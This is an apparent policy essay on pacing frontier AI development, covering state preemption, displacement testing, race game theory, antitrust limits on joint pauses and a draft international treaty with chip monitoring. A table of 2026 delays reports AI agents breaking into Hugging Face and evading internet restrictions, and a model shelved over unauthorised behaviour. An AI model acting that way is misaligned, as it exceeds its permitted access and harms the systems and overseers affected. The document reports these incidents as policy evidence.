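The main dispute over American legislation is about preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws. In 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax bill, which Amodei called "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A later proposal, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would have blocked certain kinds of state AI law for three years while relying on existing liability and new transparency rules.

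Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of rules would burden developers without making anyone much safer. They argue that a model is the same product in every state, so one good safety test should be enough. Opponents worry that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

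The Frontier Act would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. This would affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers could therefore build equally capable models that fall outside the Act.

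How many state laws a federal law overrides matters more for keeping people from becoming obsolete than any of the testing rules. The Frontier Act would leave states free to regulate how people and businesses use AI, so a state could still restrict its use in particular jobs. A general ban on state AI laws could have prevented such restrictions for a decade.

### Testing for obsolescence

Like the tests Amodei wants, the Frontier Act's assessments would not cover the replacement of workers. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A model that replaced a million office workers over five years would cause no single incident and no property damage, so its developer would not have to report the job losses.

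European law may leave regulators more room, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", which could arguably cover mass displacement. But the code of practice that developers can follow to comply focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Amodei proposes policies separate from testing to address job loss, such as better statistics, wage insurance and income support. This makes sense up to a point, because engineers can't fix unemployment by retraining the model. But his testing proposals would not delay a model until those policies were ready.

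A regulator could build tests for displacement on existing work. Anthropic's framework already covers automated research, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to disclose how well AI can automate specific research tasks. A regulator could ask for the same disclosure about bookkeeping or customer service. It could give a model and experienced workers the same 200 real assignments, then have employers judge the results without knowing who did which.

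The most informative result would be how much human time each assignment still needed. Suppose a bookkeeper takes two hours over an assignment, while the model does it for $5, plus ten minutes of checking by a person. At a wage of $30 an hour, the cost falls from $60 to $10. If the amount of work stayed the same, an employer would need one person for every 12 it had needed before. After the model's release, the regulator could check such a forecast against payroll records and developers' data on how customers use the model.

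Loss of influence is harder to measure, but some tests are possible. To find out whether officials really supervise an AI system, testers could insert 100 wrong recommendations among the system's own. If the officials caught only five, their approval would provide little oversight. An agency could also work without AI for a week to see whether its staff could still take over.

Another measure is how many people would have to cooperate for a government to carry out an illegal order. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because they have their own values and interests. It proposes that Congress approve major government uses of AI. Suppose a tax authority replaced 5,000 auditors with AI run by 50 people. A president who wanted to harass opponents through their tax returns would then need the cooperation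 of one hundredth as many people, and Congress could consider that reduction before approving the AI.

These tests would have to cover employers and public agencies as well as developers, because the same model can help nurses in one hospital and replace them in another. A labour ministry could probably run the workplace tests better than an agency that specialises in bioweapons and cyberattacks.

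## Can one company or one country slow down alone?

No American law yet requires an AI company to slow down, so any slowdown depends on the companies themselves. A company that slows alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Its leaders may also believe they are more careful than those rivals, so giving up the lead would make everyone less safe. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view from June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. If every company reasons this way, none of them will slow down.

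### Two ways to describe the race

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows A's payoffs under two sets of illustrative numbers, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because A gains by racing even if it is certain that B will slow down. A binding rule, such as a fine of 2 for racing, helps by cutting A's payoffs from racing to 2 and −1, which makes slowing down the better choice in both cases. Companies that expect to compete for years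 can sometimes keep a bargain without a law, since each can punish cheating by racing in the next round, but this works badly if one round may decide the race.

The assurance game changes only one number. A now fears the technology enough that winning alone is worth 2, so it prefers to slow down if B does and to race if B races. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A and racing 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should slow down if *p* is above one half. An inspector who raised A's confidence that B will slow down from 40% to 80% could change A's decision without any law or fine.

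Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats the real race as a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's leaders talk as if it were an assurance game. They said in June that they expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same without ever having to slow down if it expected some rival to refuse, and Tech Trenches called Anthropic's statement "a pledge that never has to be kept". Companies' behavior when slowing down requires a sacrifice is better evidence than such statements.

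Neither game gives much hope for preventing obsolescence. A developer might hold back because it fears a disaster that would also hurt its own staff and shareholders. But lost jobs and political influence mainly affect other people, and replacing workers is a large part of what the developer sells. A developer that considers only its own payoff might therefore prefer that both companies race. Trust between companies could then lead them to slow down to avoid a catastrophe, but not to protect workers.

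### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

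Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or teams take full precautions if this comes to more than 1. If each team knows only its own skill, the weakest teams cut safety most. If all teams know everyone's skill, the leader chooses safety of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in skill over the second team. A leader with a long lead can afford to be careful.

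The next table applies the paper's formulas with *μ* set to 1, which gives the full range of skill the same weight as the full range of safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any skill level | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

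More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win in a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams. OpenAI makes a promise of this kind in its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes. If a careful project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it.

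The paper's surprising result is that teams are safest when they know least about skill. This is compatible with the assurance game, in which information helps, because the information is different. Knowing that B is keeping its safety promises helps A, but knowing that B is close behind tempts A to cut corners. An embedded evaluator should therefore confirm that a company is following its rules without revealing how good its next model is, which is difficult because AI companies advertise their test scores.

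These percentages aren't forecasts, and the model covers only disasters. A project that safely replaced every worker would count as a complete success.

### What companies have done

Anthropic has weakened its early promises. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for its fourth risk level by the time it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning signs that the promise covered, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that it had defined the main thresholds and that the 2023 policy was outdated. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid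 slowing development* (2026). This exception means the company could keep developing in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the statement on pacing. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted a way to check that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

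Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then a global agreement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, which let others watch it but don't slow it down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

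Later that month, several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Tam's *United States* lists among the administration's voluntary safeguards. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Those measures might make a company more careful, but they don't limit how fast it develops AI.

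Companies have nevertheless delayed models and training in 2026, some because something went wrong and others before anything had.

| When | Delay | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | Chosen in advance |
| July–August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Incident: its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Incident: an agent evaded internet restrictions |
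| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic postpones training its next model | Chosen in advance |

OpenAI's summer pause lasted two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes its September pause. Delays like these are closer to repairs than pacing, since a company has little choice but to stop when its agents are attacking other firms. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra falls between repair and pacing, because KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes it to safety concerns inside OpenAI, not to an accident. Anthropic also suspended two models for several weeks over the summer, but only to comply with export controls.

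Delays chosen in advance are better evidence of whether a company will give up some of its lead to be cautious. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He called the November delay of at least six weeks very substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. Anthropic says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will extend the delay if security is still not good enough in January.

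The November delay may set Anthropic back less than this suggests. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders cannot check the original date or the new one. But Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and the company has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

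Meanwhile, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. One company can evidently slow itself down for weeks or months, but there is no sign that this slowed the industry.

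Leading by example has worked better for measures less demanding than slowing down. thezvi quotes Amodei's account of a "race to the top", in which recruits tell rival employers that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and the rivals then take an interest in it. OpenAI quickly promised to accept embedded evaluators, which fits this account. thezvi objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which pushes the others to go faster. Rivals have good reason to copy a practice that attracts staff, but when one company delays, the others mainly gain a chance to get ahead.

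### Why companies cannot simply agree

Companies that won't slow down alone could agree to do it together, but American competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat some, including those to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or sell products.

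Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Court's reason was that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, which would come to $6 billion if a pact cost customers $2 billion.

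The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause similar work until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but its rivals may not follow. A formal pact carries the greatest legal risk. Hiring a common auditor reduces that risk, though one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. If a law requires the pause, most of the risk disappears because the companies are obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead notes that the commitments, checks and penalties that make private pacts work also help a plaintiff prove that the pacts exist.

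Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down AI. Stan (2026) describes the class action, filed on 18 September, in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a government waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs say this proves the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. The weak point in their case is that the defendants kept releasing models, which would be odd if they had agreed to slow down. In November a judge refused to let SpaceX's AI division separate itself from what appears to be the same case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

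AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller AI company, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. Schnabel and Crane, in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), prefer a bill that would protect legitimate collaboration on security risks.

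Antitrust guidance could be enough to let companies warn one another about attacks or faults. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which federal agencies accepted the sharing of technical information about cyber threats. An agreement about release dates or training budgets is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, and guidance can't stop private plaintiffs from suing. A lasting joint slowdown therefore needs legislation, which would be necessary anyway if the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. A pact to protect jobs would probably do even worse in court than a safety pact, because its purpose would be to deny employers a cheaper product.

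### How much of its lead a country would spend

A government can order its own companies to slow down, but not a rival country's. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. thezvi thinks the lead is larger if measured by how far Chinese developers could push the frontier on their own. Alberto also thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead, but Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap. Only Amodei gives a figure, and it suits his argument because a lead of that size would let the United States slow down a little but not relax export controls.

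If *L* is the lead in months, and the United States and its rival advance at fractions *q* and *r* of their usual speed, the lead lasts

*L*/(*r* − *q*)

months, as long as *r* is greater than *q*. The table uses a lead of nine months, the middle of Amodei's range.

| | Rival at full speed | Rival at three-quarters speed | Rival at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
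| United States at half speed | 18 months | 3 years | Lead does not shrink |

Pacing uses up a lead much more slowly than a pause does. If the leader stops, a follower may also slow down because it has fewer new models to learn from. This supports thezvi's view that the lead is larger than it looks.

Chip export controls are meant to reduce *r*. With fewer advanced chips, Chinese companies can run fewer experiments and smaller training runs. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a developer with the same methods but a quarter of the computing power would reach a given quality a year later, and one with a sixteenth would reach it two years later. Amodei also wants limits on exports of chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would also act against unauthorised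 distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival model's answers. Theft and distillation let a developer catch up using far fewer chips. The controls also depend on officials finding out where chips end up.

Export controls can also increase enmity, which offsets the benefit of a larger lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity, so controls that double both leave the leader no safer. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers", Alberto reports. Controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips, so the added lead might be temporary.

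### Whether losing the race is worse than running it

Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If the winner gains lasting power over everyone else, a careful country that falls behind can no longer protect anyone, including its own citizens. Anthropic's June essay adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

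Others think the race is the greater danger, because it matters little which country wins if nobody can control the AI it builds. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. His colleague Leo Gao compared a coming surge in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

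Suppose a country that races has an 80% chance of finishing first, and the race carries a 30% risk of disaster. If the country slows down, its chance of finishing first falls to 50% and the risk falls to 10%. Its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and the rival's success is worth *v*. Racing is then worth 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) and slowing is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*), so slowing is better if *v* is above about 0.35. If the rival is so careless that slowing reduces the risk only to 25%, *v* has to be above about 0.79. The case for slowing alone therefore depends on how bad the rival's victory would be and how careful the rival is. Someone who thinks the rival is both tyrannical and reckless will want to race, but may have very little evidence for that view.

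A short unilateral slowdown looks manageable on Amodei's own figures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's more ambitious plan puts international coordination first. Starting at home would also test whether the rules work before anyone asks another country to adopt them. But Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so even a government that felt safe from China might hesitate to slow down.

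American workers can become obsolete whichever country wins the AI race, because American companies will sell employers the AI that replaces their workers. A government worried about this could let research continue but slow the use of AI in workplaces, for example with the tax on automation discussed earlier. It would give up some income, but much less of its technical lead than if it slowed research. It would still face some pressure from the race, because sales to employers help pay for research and a rival that automated its factories and army sooner could become stronger in other ways.

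## What would an international agreement have to contain?

An international agreement could ease the pressure to race by holding rival countries to the same limits. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty of this kind. The institute is a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. The draft has fifteen articles and gives numbers for most of its limits, so it shows in unusual detail what states would have to accept.

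### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of its executive council, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the treaty from day to day. The limits on training would be as follows:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
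| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and driverless cars |
| Above 10²³, to improve a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

These limits are strict. The 150-megawatt data centre described earlier would reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. Companies could keep running those models but not improve them much. Members would also have to place under international monitoring every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

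Scher and colleagues argue that limits on compute would fail without limits on research. Sixteen H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the draft agreement can safely leave a group that small unmonitored. But better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which weakens any compute cap. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, after four years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in nine days. If methods kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, and another such advance might come with little warning.

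The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across hidden sites. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

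Their reasoning is sound if the aim is a halt that lasts for decades. But research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal, and a better way to train a model to read scans might also work for a chatbot. Officials would have to classify the research before anyone knew what else it could be used for.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

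The proposal has stages because governments are unlikely to accept all these terms at once. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack infrastructure such as power grids. They would then set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test inspections. Once the treaty was in force, researchers would use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

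Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors. They also concede that it could help authoritarian governments. The draft mainly controls training, which is probably a greater weakness now than when they wrote it. They warn that once AI can do a large part of AI research, a treaty would also have to control what existing models do, which takes more intrusive monitoring. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic suggests that a treaty signed now might need those controls from the start.

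### Three other designs

In 2023, OpenAI proposed an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Any AI project above a certain size or capability would have to admit inspectors, pass audits and accept limits on how it deployed its systems. States would lose some secrecy and the final say over their largest projects, but their companies could keep building stronger models. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant holds, but nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligence is safe, so the agency would lack a comparable standard to enforce. OpenAI also wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, presumably including jobs, to individual countries.

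A joint project would go further. OpenAI has briefly mentioned that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. If all the leading developers joined, they would have no rivals to race, which is the extreme case of the mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommend. But each state would have to give up its independent frontier programme and rely on an organisation it only partly controlled. Members would have to agree where to put the computers, who could use the results, and what to do if a country left and took its scientists' knowledge with it.

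Deterrence does not require a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project to stop the rival from gaining lasting dominance, and that fear of sabotage would discourage states from seeking such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Attacks could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to strikes on data centres.

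Deterrence works only if states can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary development. If they watched 20 harmless training runs a year and had a 2% chance of misjudging each one, they would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and 87% in five years. Deterrence also restrains only a state's rivals. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, a country has as much reason to stop its own project as anyone else's.

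| Design | What a state gives up | What it keeps | Likely effect on obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and research on general-purpose AI | Existing models and specialised AI | Slows general AI but allows specialised replacements for workers |
| Inspection agency | Secrecy and the final say over its largest projects | Its own AI companies and their progress | Little, unless the standards cover jobs |
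| Joint project | An independent frontier programme | A share in the results | Depends on who controls the project and its income |
| Deterrence | The hope of dominance and the safety of its data centres | Freedom from any formal commitment | Almost none |

### Where diplomacy stands

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They left open which incidents would call for a warning and what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely case would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country.

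The American and Chinese governments can share only what they know about AI safety incidents, and neither can yet rely on its companies to report them. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no American federal law requires AI developers to do so. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, and some lack the technical skill to do it. National rules on incident reporting are therefore a first step towards even this modest cooperation.

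In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026), but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

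These steps belong to the first two stages of the draft's path. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

Talks at the United Nations are less advanced. At a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate statement, the Paris Call for AI Security. He wants countries to open their markets only to companies that accept the statement's principles. That condition would give companies a commercial reason to comply, which most international statements on AI do not.

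In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that the group cited mass unemployment among the dangers but did not specify what the red lines should be. With weeks left, Guterres is still asking states to start talking, so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

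### Would states join and comply?

Scher and colleagues admit that governments aren't yet willing to sign their treaty. They think leaders would be willing if they understood the risk, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. But Trump has heard such warnings from the heads of the leading AI companies and still promises not to rein in superintelligence. Public pressure for a treaty is also small. About a hundred people demonstrated for one outside OpenAI's headquarters in November, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*, although the organisers announced rallies in about twenty cities. A serious accident might persuade leaders faster than arguments have.

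Even if the United States and China signed an agreement, they would need to restrain other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. They would rely mainly on controlling the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A country that stayed out of the agreement would struggle to replace either company.

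This advantage may not last, because China is building its own chip industry. Many chips are also missing from official records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand hidden chips could reach the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

The two leading powers, the United States and China, would be hardest to police. Inspecting a suspicious site would require the executive council's unanimous agreement, so each could block inspections on its own territory. Each would therefore have to rely on its own spies, on whistleblowers and ultimately on the threat of force. Between them, the treaty would resemble deterrence by sabotage, though better information about ordinary data centres should make false alarms less likely.

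### Surveillance and force

OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might not work even then. Scher and colleagues reply that monitoring under their treaty would mostly cover chips and a small number of researchers. They also think the present course threatens freedom more, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it.

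That comparison is persuasive if someone would otherwise build superintelligence soon. If it is decades away, people would live under the new powers for decades and have much less to gain from them. A government could abuse the power to track researchers by calling a critic's work prohibited. Under the draft, unapproved training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A state that wanted to damage a competitor's AI industry could use that presumption to justify an attack.

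The proposed agreement includes some safeguards against the misuse of force. A state that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. The executive council would then review the attack. But because the council decides by consensus, it presumably could not condemn the United States or China without that country's own vote. Smaller countries would have no such veto. An independent court would be a better check, though both powers would be reluctant to accept one.

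### A treaty against obsolescence

The draft would still help workers, because it is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and people would still be needed for any essential tasks AI could not yet do. But it explicitly permits research on industrial automation and specialised robots, and companies could keep selling their existing models. A country could therefore automate most of its offices and factories without breaking the treaty.

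Like AI companies, governments have less reason to act against obsolescence than against a disaster that would also hurt them. Obsolescence could even make a government richer and less dependent on its citizens, which some rulers would welcome. Even a government that wanted to protect its people would worry about falling behind other countries. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One automates freely and grows by 5% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 2%. After 20 years, the first country's economy is 79% larger than the second's, and it can afford a much stronger army.

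Trade rules could offset part of this disadvantage. If an automated factory abroad makes a product for $60 and a domestic factory that keeps its workers makes it for $100, an import charge of $40 removes the price difference. The charge doesn't help the domestic factory sell to other countries, however, and customers at home still pay more. Such charges would work best if treaty members made up most of the world market, so that an automating country had few other places to sell. Officials would have to work out how much human labour went into each product, and exporters would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

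A treaty that protected people's income and political power seems more promising than one that protected their jobs, because it would slow its members' economic growth less. Members could still automate their factories and become rich, while agreeing on a minimum tax on income from AI so that no country could attract companies by offering a lower rate. They could also agree to keep enough people in their armies, police forces and ministries that a ruler could not carry out an illegal order without many of them.

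The understanding reached in Shenzhen is a small step in that direction, but a country could satisfy it by having one general approve everything an automated army does. A treaty would therefore have to set minimum numbers of people. It would also have to cover the police, although governments usually regard policing as a domestic matter.

The easiest change would be to the terms for ending the ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want to require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift the limits. Making this a binding condition would give every government that wanted stronger AI a reason to carry out reforms first. The United States and China would still have to judge whether each had met the condition, and if both were impatient for stronger AI, they could accept very little progress.

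## How could compliance with limits be checked?

An agreement eases the pressure to race only if each side has good reason to believe the other is keeping it. As in the assurance game described earlier, inspectors could provide that confidence, but they need something they can find and count.

### Why chips are the usual target

AI progress depends on chips, training methods and data. People can memorise methods and copy data, but chips are physical objects, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100 chips cost around $310 million. AI chips are also specialised, so few buyers have a reason to own that many except to develop frontier AI. TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, so inspectors could monitor nearly all the new supply at a small number of factories.

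Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities, but these are hard to predict before training, so they settle for limits on compute. To check such limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are and what those chips are computing.

### From the factory to the data centre

Under the draft treaty, monitoring would start when a factory makes a chip's memory and processor, and continue until someone installs the chip at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Within 120 days, each member would submit a register listing the locations and serial numbers of its larger groups of chips, then update it every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

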